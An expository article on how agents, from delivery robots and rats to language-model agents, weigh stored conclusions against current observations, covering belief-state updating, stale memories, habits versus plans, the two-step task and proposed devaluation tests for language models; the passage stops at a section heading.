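# Agents that reason from past conclusions and agents that reason from current observations

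## What an agent can reason from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user. At each step, an agent can reason from what it currently observes or reuse an earlier conclusion, such as a plan, a rule, or a judgment on a question of fact. Most agents do both. The balance hardly matters while the world stays the same, because earlier conclusions still hold. When the world changes, an agent that relies on them can go wrong with no outward sign of trouble. This problem occurs in animal habits, in machines that learn by imitating people, and in language-model agents that keep notes between sessions.

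Most of what follows uses the example of a delivery robot in an office building. The robot's log contains the entry "door B is open". The robot has just come round a corner, and its camera now shows door B. It must decide whether to drive on.

### Why the present is often not enough

An observation is what the agent receives from its environment at the current step, here a camera image. The history is the sequence of the agent's past observations and actions. A policy is the rule that turns the agent's available information into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. We write π(a | o) for a policy that uses only the current observation o, and π(a | h) for one that also uses the history h.

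An agent that chooses actions from its current observation alone, π(a | o), can do worse than one with a memory, as robotics researchers have known for a long time. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot finding its way round a large building. Its movements sometimes fail, its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, and many places look alike. The building is partially observable, which means that the robot's observation does not settle what state the world is in. The paper calls it "naive" to map the latest observation straight to an action, since the robot would then do the same thing in every spot that looks the same. Some randomness helps a little by getting the robot out of loops, but it needs memory to act well.

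Their smallest example is a row of four cells. Cell 3, the goal, looks different from the other three, which look identical. The robot can try to move east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way. If a wall blocks the movement, the robot stays put. It starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability. It tries to move east and sees a plain cell, so the probabilities that it is in cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries east again and sees another plain cell, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

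The best move has changed even though the camera image has stayed the same. At the start, moving east and moving west each had a one-in-three chance of reaching the goal on the next move. After two moves, west has a chance of about 0.68 and east about 0.22. No policy of the form π(a | o) can adjust to this change, because its only input, the camera image, is the same.

Those probabilities make up a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible present states of the world, given the history. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past: once the agent has it, older observations add nothing about where things stand now. The agent can throw the raw history away and lose nothing, provided that the model it used for the computation was right. (That proviso turns out to matter a good deal.)

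### One door, in numbers

Thrun, Burgard and Fox (2005), in *Probabilistic robotics*, work through the computation for a robot with a poor camera in front of a door. If the door is open, the camera returns "open" with probability 0.6 and "closed" with probability 0.4. If the door is closed, it returns "closed" with probability 0.8 and "open" with probability 0.2. The robot begins with 0.5 on each possibility, and the camera returns "open". Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that reading:

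- open: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- closed: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Dividing both by their sum, 0.40, makes them add up to one, so the belief that the door is open is now 0.75. Next the robot pushes the door. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open, so the belief rises to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95 before the robot looks again. A second "open" reading raises it to about 0.983.

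At every update, the agent first predicts the new state from its action, then corrects that prediction using the observation. The new belief b′(s′) is proportional to O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), where b is the old belief, the sum runs over all old states s, T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′.

Suppose this was door B at nine in the morning, and the robot then wrote "door B is open" in its log. Two hours later it comes back and the camera returns "closed". The textbook example assumes that only the robot can move the door, so the elapsed time makes no difference, and the new reading lowers the belief that the door is open only from 0.983 to 0.967. That assumption is unrealistic in a building with people in it. If we assume, for illustration, that a door has a 0.3 chance of ending up in the other position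 after two hours, the belief falls to 0.69 before the robot looks, and the "closed" reading lowers it to 0.53. A second, independent "closed" reading lowers it to 0.36.

With the same log, camera and arithmetic, the robot can end up at 0.97 or 0.53, depending on how likely doors are to move in its model. An agent can follow the rules for weighing its past and still be too slow to revise its conclusions if its model of change is wrong. Thrun and colleagues list unmodelled people and errors in the map among the things that break the method's central assumption, that the state in the model captures everything relevant to what happens next.

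### Records and stored conclusions

At nine o'clock, the robot could have written a record or a stored conclusion. A record is a stored account of what the agent observed and did, without a judgement drawn from it, such as "09:00, camera 'open'; pushed; camera 'open'". A stored conclusion is a judgement, rule, value or plan that the agent worked out earlier and keeps for reuse, such as "door B is open".

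The robot can use the record as evidence in the calculation above, because the record has a time and a source with a known error rate, and the robot can discount it accordingly. The stored conclusion "door B is open" leaves out the figure of 0.983, the time of nine o'clock and the poor quality of the camera. A robot that treats this conclusion as a fact is using it in place of weighing the evidence.

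In one version of this shortcut, the agent keeps only the most probable state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues reject this as insufficient in general. An agent that is lost should sometimes stop and ask for directions, and it can choose to do so only if it has tracked its own uncertainty. Thrun and colleagues warn against treating even a probability of 0.983 as certainty when a mistake would have serious consequences. Their example is an aircraft on autopilot with that probability of not crashing.

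Losing the evidence for a conclusion does the most harm when the conclusion turns out to be false. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that reads several files, decides that one function is causing a failing test, and compresses everything it has read into a note that it has found the root cause. When later checks contradict the note, the agent needs to know why it settled on that function and which other explanations it rejected, but the note records only its conclusion.

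The line between conclusions and evidence is not perfectly sharp, because a belief state is itself the product of earlier reasoning. It is closer to evidence because every new observation revises it. Some memory designs for language-model agents aim at something similar. *Eywa* (2026) describes a system that never rewrites the raw text it received, but uses new evidence to repair, replace or reject the beliefs derived from that text. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes one that stores conclusions with their dates, pointers to the evidence and a score for how strongly the evidence supports them. The score is a language model's estimate and not a calibrated probability, so it is weaker than the robot's 0.983, but still much better than a conclusion stored without a score.

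An entry's reliability also depends on who made it. If another robot wrote "door B is open", an agent reading the entry has to consider how far to trust that robot, as well as the camera's error rate. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues more generally that first-hand observations should be treated differently from claims by an agent there is no reason to trust. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that memory items keep their source, the period for which they hold, any conflicts with other items, and a record of the later decisions they influenced.

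A stored item that was true when written and is no longer true is a stale memory. Only a conclusion, such as "door B is open", can go stale in this way, because a dated observation, such as "at 09:00 the camera returned 'open'", remains true after the door closes. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) observes that outdated knowledge often fails without any overt sign, because it can still be highly relevant in meaning to the question. For example, a search of the log for "door B" will find the stale entry just as easily after the door has closed.

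### Three robots that look the same

Three robots reach door B at eleven o'clock with the same log entry. The camera-only robot ignores the log and starts from a 0.5 probability that the door is open each time it looks. The weighing robot combines the log with the camera as in the calculation above, which it can do because it also kept the time and the readings behind the entry. The log-following robot reads "open" in the log and drives, using its camera only to steer. The other two drive whenever their belief that the door is open exceeds 0.7, a threshold chosen for illustration.

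| Robot | Camera returns "open" | Camera returns "closed" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera-only | belief 0.75, drives | belief 0.33, stops |
| Weighing | belief 0.87, drives | belief 0.53, stops and looks again |
| Log-following | drives | drives |

On an ordinary day the door is open, the camera returns "open", and all three drive through. Someone watching from the corridor could tell them apart only when the log and the camera disagree.

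When the camera and the log disagree, the log may still be right. This camera returns "closed" on 40% of looks at an open door, and each time the camera-only robot stops unnecessarily, which the log-following robot never does. When the door is closed, the camera-only robot drives at it one time in five, and the log-following robot does so every time.

One way to measure what a memory contributes is to compare the agent with a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent's performance on the same task with its stored memory removed. If the log-following robot loses its log and falls back on a single look through the camera, its collisions at closed doors drop from every trip to one in five, but its needless stops at open doors rise from none to two in five. Averaging over both kinds of door could make the log look harmless or even helpful, so the comparison has to treat them separately.

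An agent's general design does not show which of the three it is. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the policy of a language-model agent as a = π(o, m, Q), where o is the observation, m is whatever the agent retrieves from memory and Q is the task. All three robots fit this formula. For the camera-only robot, m is empty. The log-following robot receives o, but o does not affect its choice when m contains an answer.

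### Where conclusions sit

A stored conclusion is most visible in a log, which is external memory such as a text file, a database or a graph of linked facts. People can read, date and delete its entries.

Conclusions are also stored in the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. If the robot learned to drive in a building where door B always stood open, its network may steer towards door B without any entry that a person could inspect. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports on deliberately training a user's facts into a language model's weights. The resulting memory did well on recent material, but it lost facts as they aged and failed to detect when a fact had never been recorded. The paper's remedy is to generate an answer from the weights and then check it against a text store.

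The third place is the session's context, which consists of the messages, tool outputs and partial reasoning that the agent has accumulated since it started the current job. It is easy to overlook because nobody set it up as a memory. If the robot concluded ten minutes ago that door B was open and planned its route accordingly, every later step of the route depends on that conclusion, even if the log contains nothing about doors.

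Where an agent's past conclusions are stored affects how easily one can measure a baseline without them. One can delete conclusions from external memory, or clear them from the context by starting a new session. Removing a conclusion from the weights generally requires more training, which may change other behaviour too.

### Precedent by design

Some systems work entirely by reusing old decisions. In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the approach in artificial intelligence to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding in the early 1980s. In the legal branch of case-based reasoning, Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts studied how courts use precedents, and its system HYPO used past cases to build arguments for both parties instead of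 producing a single answer. For any agent, a precedent is a past case and its decision, which the agent uses to decide a similar present case.

Aamodt and Plaza describe a cycle of four steps. First, the program retrieves the past case most similar to the new problem. The cases must be similar in relevant features. A physician who remembers a patient from two weeks ago, for example, should be responding to the symptoms and not the hair colour. The program then reuses the old solution by copying it or adapting it to the differences between the cases. A more thorough form of reuse replays the reasoning that led to the old solution, including the alternatives it ruled out, so the case must contain more than the answer. In the revise step, the program tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. Finally, it retains what it has learned, including any failures.

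Some of the early systems also stored the reasons for a decision. CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, kept a causal explanation with each case. When its old cases did not yield a correct solution, it used a causal model of the heart, which was slower, and saved the result as a new case.

The harmful kind of precedent-following is choosing an action because it was chosen before in a similar case, without checking that the reasons for it still hold. A case-based reasoning program does this when it copies old solutions and never revises them. Even the revise step offers limited protection, because the program usually tests a solution only after applying it. The result of a medical treatment may take months to appear, and Aamodt and Plaza advise marking the case as unevaluated until then. If the robot tests "drive through door B" in the real world and the door is closed, it hits the door. CHEF,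 a program that planned recipes, first tried its plans in an internal model and recorded what had made earlier ones fail, which is safer as long as the model is right. For the robot, looking at the door before driving takes less effort than either kind of test.

### Four things that can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned or stored something and those in which it now acts. The term covers at least four kinds of change, and an agent needs different evidence to notice each. The model of Kaelbling and colleagues helps distinguish them because it separately represents the state of the world, what each action does (the function T above), and what each outcome is worth (a reward function R).

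The simplest kind of change is a change in the facts. For example, if somebody shuts door B, the state is different but T and R stay the same, and the agent will see that the door is shut after one or two observations.

A change in how the world responds to actions is harder to see. If the caretaker fits door B with a latch, pushing no longer opens it, but the door looks the same. The robot finds out when it pushes and nothing happens. Until then, a stored plan that begins "push door B" is wrong even if every entry about the door's position is correct.

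Then there is what outcomes are worth. The room behind door B becomes a meeting room, and the staff no longer want a robot passing through. Neither the camera image nor the behaviour of the door contains any trace of this. The news has to arrive as a lower reward, a complaint or a new instruction. (Experimenters who want to tell habits from plans in animals rely on a change of this sort.)

Last, the mix of tasks can change. Most parcels used to go to the east wing, and now most go to the west wing. The doors, pushes and rewards haven't changed, but the rule "if the label is unreadable, try the east wing first" now usually picks the wrong wing. The robot can't detect this change from a single delivery and would have to keep count over many.

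The weighing robot, as described so far, handles only the change in the facts. It revises its belief about the door's position, but its assumptions about how doors respond to a push, what a delivery is worth and where parcels usually go are also stored conclusions. After the caretaker's visit, it will plan to push door B as readily as the log-following robot.

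## Habits and plans: stored values and recomputed values

Psychologists have long used rats to distinguish a reused conclusion from a fresh one. They change the value of an outcome without changing anything the rat can see, then watch whether the rat behaves differently. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from rewards, later defined this distinction precisely.

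A model-free learner keeps one number for each action, its value, and adjusts that number each time the action pays off or fails to:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward that just followed it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single result moves the value. If α is 0.5 and the reward is always 1.0, a value that starts at 0 rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The stored value records how rewarding the action has been, but not what the reward was.

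A model-based learner keeps a model of what each action leads to and a separate estimate of what each result is worth. It works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(s | a) V(s)

The sum runs over the possible results s, P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to s, and V(s) is the current worth of s. This is a one-step lookahead, and a longer plan repeats it for each further step. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the trade-off between lookahead and stored values in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. Lookahead is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a change in the worth of a result immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. Stored values can be used quickly but take longer to correct.

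### Two levers

Suppose lever A delivers food worth 1.0 and lever B delivers water worth 0.6. After enough practice, both kinds of learner value A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, and both press A.

The experimenter now makes the food worthless to the rat, away from the levers, for example by giving it the pellets in another cage and then making it ill. The model-based learner sets V(food) to 0. Its lookahead gives 1 × 0 = 0 for lever A and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for lever B, so it switches to B on its first choice. The model-free learner hasn't pressed a lever since the food became worthless, so its Q(A) is still 1.0 and it presses A.

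The difference would soon disappear if the levers kept delivering food. With α at 0.5, a single press of A for worthless food lowers Q(A) to 0.5, below the 0.6 for B, so the model-free learner switches too. With α at 0.1, the switch takes five presses. Experimenters therefore run the test in extinction, with the levers delivering nothing.

Stored values still change during extinction, because a press that brings nothing is a result with r = 0. Each such press lowers Q(A) by the same amount whether or not the food has been spoiled. Model-free rats should therefore behave the same with spoiled food as with good food, and a difference between the two groups suggests that the rats know what lever A delivers. Akam and colleagues add that a second lever controls for a general loss of interest in pressing.

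### What rats do

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this test, called outcome devaluation, in 1981. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets by letting the rats eat their fill in the home cage or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The rats then return to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets. To pass, a rat must know that pressing produces pellets and act on their current value to it.

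After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food than for one they still want. Adams found in 1982 that after extensive training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call the flexible behaviour goal-directed and the inflexible behaviour a habit. A common reading is that practice moves control from a model-based system to a model-free one.

A rat that habitually presses a lever after hundreds of presses in the same box is not necessarily consulting a stored value. Repetition alone might have tied the response to the box. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts explain habits by repetition instead of model-free learning. A devaluation test would detect either kind of habit but could not distinguish between them.

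Rats also learn things they have no immediate use for. Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929, and Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known demonstration a year later. Hungry rats ran a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found no food for ten days and made many wrong turns, then found food on the eleventh day. By the next day, these rats made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

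A learner that stores only action values has trouble improving quickly once food appears. During the ten days without food, no turn is rewarded, so every value stays at zero. When food appears, a common kind of model-free learner raises the value of the last turn, then on a later run the value of the turn before it, and so on back to the entrance. The rats improved much faster than that, so they had evidently remembered something about the layout.

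### Practice does not reliably do the same to people

If practice turns plans into habits in rats, it should do the same in people. One experiment had shown this effect before de Wit and colleagues published their study. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported on 31 people who practised pressing keys for snacks. Those who had practised over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had practised for one day.

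De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce stronger habits through longer training, with at least 24 people in each group, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that no more shocks would come there, and tested them without delivering any shocks. A person with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but the group with more practice did not do this more than the other group. Longer training also did not strengthen habits in a version with loud noise, a task with rewards, or two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

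This doesn't show that people have no habits, since thirty-three trials is little practice compared with years of locking the same front door. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported inducing habits with a phone game that people played in their own time. Longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation, though the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite getting more practice. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour and not with habit, which doesn't fit well with treating a habit and a stored value as the same thing.

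The five failures also affect how to interpret a failed devaluation test. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value. One explanation is that they form habits too strongly. But Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recount in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that the patients in one such experiment also knew less about which response earned which outcome. A person who doesn't know what a button does won't know to stop pressing it when its outcome loses value. De Wit and colleagues therefore lean towards weak goal-directed control as the explanation. An agent that persists after devaluation may be relying on a stored value or trying to look ahead with a poor model.

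### Storing where things lead

An agent does not have to choose between storing the final value and recomputing everything. It can store how often each state tends to follow from the present one, and multiply by what those states are worth at the time. Peter Dayan proposed this arrangement, called the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

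M(s, s′) = the expected discounted number of future visits to s′, starting from s

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

"Discounted" means that a visit t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later visits count for less. R(s′) is the reward in state s′. The table M already sums up how states follow one another, so when a reward changes, the agent changes one entry in R, and multiplying M by R once gives the new value of every state. *Reward Bases* makes the same point by writing M as the sum I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I stands for the present state and T is the table of one-step transition probabilities.

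This would be enough to explain the rats' behavior in the maze. The rats learn M during ten days of wandering, the food changes one reward, and the new values follow from M and the rewards without any mental search through the corridors. It would also be enough to pass outcome devaluation, so neither result proves that a rat looks ahead step by step. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning along these lines.

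An experimenter must change which states follow which to distinguish the successor representation from true lookahead. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, describes a 2017 experiment in which Ida Momennejad and colleagues did this with human participants. Participants first learned two sequences. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid $10. State 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid $1. Next, they started from the middle states, 3 and 4, and never saw states 1 and 2. For some participants, the rewards had swapped, so that state 5 now paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. For others, the transitions had swapped, so that state 3 now led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. In both cases, state 2 was now the better starting point. Finally, participants chose between states 1 and 2.

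| Learner | What it has stored | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the transitions swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-free | the value of each starting state | state 1, wrong | state 1, wrong |
| Successor representation | which states follow from each starting state | state 2, right | state 1, wrong |
| Model-based | each single link, and each reward | state 2, right | state 2, right |

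The middle row follows from the formula. After the transitions swap, the agent learns that state 3 now leads to state 6 and corrects M's row for state 3. It has not started from state 1 since the swap, so M's row for state 1 still lists state 5, and state 1 keeps its old value of $10.

People adapted better to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions. Pure lookahead does not explain this gap, and people using only a successor representation could not have adapted to swapped transitions at all, but they partly did. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably mix the two methods.

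A successor representation would let the delivery robot adapt when the room behind door B became a meeting room. Once the robot learned that driving through the room carried a penalty, it could recompute the value of every route at once. The representation would not help with the caretaker's latch, because the stored routes through the door would still be based on pushing it open. M also counts only the visits the agent makes under its current behavior, so a new reward down a corridor it never enters adds almost nothing to any value.

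### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one measurement per animal, because the outcome can lose its worth only once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that tests for stored and recomputed values in every round. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds. In each round they first chose between options A and B. Option A led to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, and option B did the reverse. In the state they reached, they made another choice, which paid money or didn't. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so there was always something to learn.

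The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Take a simplified version with a single option in each second state, and suppose that both states, and both first choices, start with a value of 0.5. A player chooses A, lands unusually in b, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5:

- A model-free learner raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75, leaves B at 0.5, and chooses A again.
- A model-based learner raises the value of state b to 0.75. Option A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. It switches to B.

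A model-free learner and a planner would both repeat their first choice after a common transition and a win, so that case alone can't distinguish them. The experimenter therefore computes how often players repeat their first choice after each of the four combinations of common or rare transition and win or loss. A win makes a model-free learner more likely to repeat the choice, whichever transition occurred. It has the same effect on a planner after a common transition, but after a rare one it makes the planner less likely to repeat the choice.

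Daw and colleagues found both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, and a rare transition weakened or reversed that effect more often than expected by chance. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value in proportions that matched each person's behaviour.

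Other researchers have questioned whether the 61% measures what it appears to. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that simply dividing learning into model-free and model-based cannot explain how people behave in the task. Mistaking a habit for a plan matters more here than mistaking a plan for a habit.

### How a fixed rule can pass for a plan

Akam and colleagues started from the practical problem that planning hardly increases how often an agent wins in the original task. Their simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free learner on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning did not improve performance. This gives animals little reason to plan, so experimenters who wanted to use the task with them were making the good and bad options more distinct.

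Akam and colleagues simulated such a version. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each second state had a single option. One state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and model-free learning on 59.4%. But the model-free learner now appeared to be planning. It showed the pattern in which a rare transition changes the effect of a reward, even though its update rule ignored transitions.

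The model-free learner falsely appeared to plan because of its preferences before each trial. When it strongly preferred one option, that option was usually correct, and correct choices produce more trials that combine a common transition with a win or a rare transition with a loss. The learner tended to repeat its choice after those trials because it already favoured that choice, but the standard analysis attributed the repetition to the events of the trial. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known correction works. When they added a term for whether the choice had been correct, the false sign of planning disappeared from the model-free learner, while about two-thirds of the real planner's sign remained.

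No such correction removes their other problem. The place where a player wins on one trial is a good clue to the best choice on the next, and a learner can turn that clue into four fixed rules:

- after a win in a, choose A
- after a win in b, choose B
- after a loss in a, choose B
- after a loss in b, choose A

Akam and colleagues call a learner that does this "reward-as-cue". It never works out where an action will lead. It acquires its rules by ordinary model-free learning and then needs no further updating, even when the good and bad states swap. Yet after choosing A and winning in b, it switches to B, as a planner would. It also wins more often than the ordinary model-free learners. The task's probabilities imply a success rate of about 60%, so a well-practised animal would have a reason to learn the rules.

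Looking at earlier trials can distinguish reward-as-cue from planning, because reward-as-cue chooses based only on the last trial, while a planner's choice depends on several. This test does not expose the strategy that Akam and colleagues call "latent-state". That strategy assumes that the world is always in one of two conditions, "a is good" or "b is good". After each trial it updates the probability of each condition by Bayes' rule, as the weighing robot does with its belief about door B. Starting from even odds, one win in b raises the probability that b is good to 0.8. If the learner allows a 2% chance that the condition has switched between trials, a second win in b raises it to about 0.94. The learner then follows a fixed rule: choose B if b is probably good and A if a is.

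With its settings tuned for reward, this learner had a win rate that did not differ significantly from the planner's. Past trials influenced both agents' choices in much the same way, and the influence faded gradually for older trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting both models to the data and comparing the fits, and they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. They warn that real experiments have far less data and that real subjects may mix strategies.

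The latent-state learner uses its history to infer which state is currently good, then chooses an action by a stored rule. The inference can be correct while the rule is out of date. Suppose the transitions reverse, so that A now usually leads to b. The learner still infers correctly that b is good, because it sees where it wins, but it still chooses B, which now usually leads to a. It wins on 32% of trials, whereas choosing A would win on 68%.

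Akam and colleagues suggest using this reversal as a remedy. If the transitions change from time to time, no fixed rule for choosing based on where the last win happened will work for long. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an animal version of the task with such reversals. After a reversal, a planner that treats the transition probabilities as known and permanent would make the same mistake as the latent-state learner, and only a planner that keeps relearning them would recover. However, in the simulations, a planner that revised its transition estimates very quickly showed less of the standard planning pattern and more of a simple effect of winning, so such a planner can be mistaken for a partly model-free one.

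This probably undermines little of the human evidence. People in the original experiments played about 200 trials and had been told how the transitions worked, so they had little time to discover a shortcut and little need for one. More practice might change that. A distracting second task normally disrupts planning, but Akam and colleagues point to a study in which people with extensive training kept making apparently model-based choices despite the distraction. They suggest that practice may have replaced planning with a latent-state rule. However, *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* found that training on the task left the measured balance much the same. By Akam's argument, people's strategies could still have changed.

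### Language models

Few studies have given language models these tests, and most recent work that combines language models with the two-step task is about people. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses language models to search for better theories of human choices. Other work concerns Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Predicting that a person will switch after a rare win is not the same as planning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines whether Centaur's architecture contains what the two-step task is supposed to require: gradual learning from feedback, an evaluation that uses the transition structure, and a memory linking the first choice to the final result.

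*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, tests the models' own choices. It runs the two-step task in games of 20 rounds, 100 games by default, and scores each model for "model-basedness". A model scores as a planner if its choices depend on the previous round's second state and reward, but the reward-as-cue rules depend on the same information. A rule such as "after a win in b, choose B" is easy for a model to apply because the whole game so far is in its context. Also, 2,000 rounds in short games is a small sample for detecting a latent-state rule. Schulz and Scheuber mention that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, showed signs of planning in a text version of a choice task, but they caution that a simple task allows many solutions.

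Devaluation experiments on language models are even rarer. Schulz and Scheuber propose one in detail but did not run it. Two identical copies of an agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one trained briefly and the other at length. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome was now worthless, and test both copies without feedback.

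If the agents kept responding for the worthless outcome, three measurements would help explain why. The first would compare copies with different amounts of training. If only the copy with long training persisted, that would suggest a habit. The second would test whether the agent could still predict which outcome each response earns. For the third, the experimenter would switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if one can be found. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, the habit had been overriding a working plan.

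A language model complicates this design because the text it learned from describes what habitual subjects do when an outcome loses its worth, so it could imitate the pattern without having acquired a habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", the same agent without the habit training but with a written account of that training in its context. If the told copy also persists, the experiment can't distinguish a trained habit from an imitation of one.

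The experiment is needed because the way developers train these systems does not settle the answer. Much of the training that teaches language models to solve problems is model-free in the technical sense, since it reinforces whatever led to reward. Such training can still teach an agent to work things out, and *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses the conditions under which it favours thinking before acting.

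The networks' internal computations don't match the textbook pair very well either. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The network learned to find rewards in new environments without any change to its weights. It stored intermediate results in its memory of the session and retrieved them when it had to decide. This strategy somewhat resembles the successor representation, and is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied reasoning about relationships, without rewards. They found that language models mostly stored separate links between pairs of things and combined them when a question required it. If that carried over to decisions, correcting a single link should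 correct every conclusion that depends on it, which is what an agent needs when transitions are swapped. Nobody seems to have tested this with rewards.

An agent can also compute the right value and fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined language-model agents that got stuck repeating a poor move in a grid world even though their observations favoured a better one. The networks' internal activity could represent the prospective value of each available move, but those values did not reliably determine the choice. Intervening on the activity associated with value improved the agents' decisions. Such an agent would fail a devaluation test in the same way as a rat with a habit, even though it neither relied on a stored value nor had a poor model of consequences.

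## When following precedent is right, and why success then proves little

An agent may be right to reuse an old conclusion, depending on how old the conclusion is, how quickly the world changes, and how good the agent's present evidence is. For a single door, a short formula covers all three factors.

### How long a log entry is worth following

Suppose door B changes position with probability h at every time step, and the robot correctly wrote down its position at step 0. Let p(k) be the probability that the entry is correct k steps later. The entry is correct at the next step if it was correct and the door stayed put, or if it was wrong and the door moved back:

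p(k+1) = (1 − h) p(k) + h (1 − p(k))

Subtracting ½ from both sides turns this into p(k+1) − ½ = (1 − 2h)(p(k) − ½). The entry's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by the factor 1 − 2h at every step, and it starts at ½, so

p(k) = ½ + ½(1 − 2h)^k

Now the robot comes back and its camera contradicts the entry. Assume that the camera is right with probability q whether the door is open or closed, that its errors are independent of the entry, and that open and closed are equally likely beforehand. If the entry is "open" and the camera returns "closed", the probability that the door is open is proportional to p(k)(1 − q), and the probability that it is closed is proportional to (1 − p(k))q. The first is larger exactly when p(k) > q, so the robot should follow whichever source is more reliable.

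| Age of the entry, in steps | Still correct in a quiet building (h = 0.02) | Still correct in a busy building (h = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 68% |
| 5 | 91% | 54% |
| 10 | 83% | 50% |
| 12 | 81% | 50% |
| 13 | 79% | 50% |

If the camera is right 80% of the time, the robot in the quiet building should follow its log for 12 steps. In the busy building, the log is only as accurate as the camera after one step and less accurate from the second step on.

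A ten-step-old entry is 83% reliable in the quiet building and barely better than chance in the busy one, yet it reads the same in both. Adding a timestamp is of limited help, because it tells the robot the entry's age, k, but not the building's rate of change, h. The robot has to learn h by observing the building, which is slow with a noisy camera. Two looks taken one step apart disagree about 33% of the time in the quiet building and 39% in the busy one, so the robot would need a few hundred such pairs to tell the buildings apart with much confidence. If it moves from the quiet building to the busy one and keeps its old value of h, it will keep trusting a nearly worthless entry over a more reliable camera.

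The rate of change matters far more here than small doubts about the original entry. If the robot was only 98.3% sure when it wrote "door B is open", as in the earlier example, the log remains more reliable than the camera for 11 steps in the quiet building instead of 12.

The robot's decision can be shaky even when it follows the more reliable source. At ten steps in the quiet building, the log is slightly more reliable than the camera, but when the two conflict, the log is right only about 55% of the time. If the log records the door as open and the camera reads "closed", a second independent "closed" reading would lower the probability that the door is open from about 55% to 24%.

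### What a look is worth

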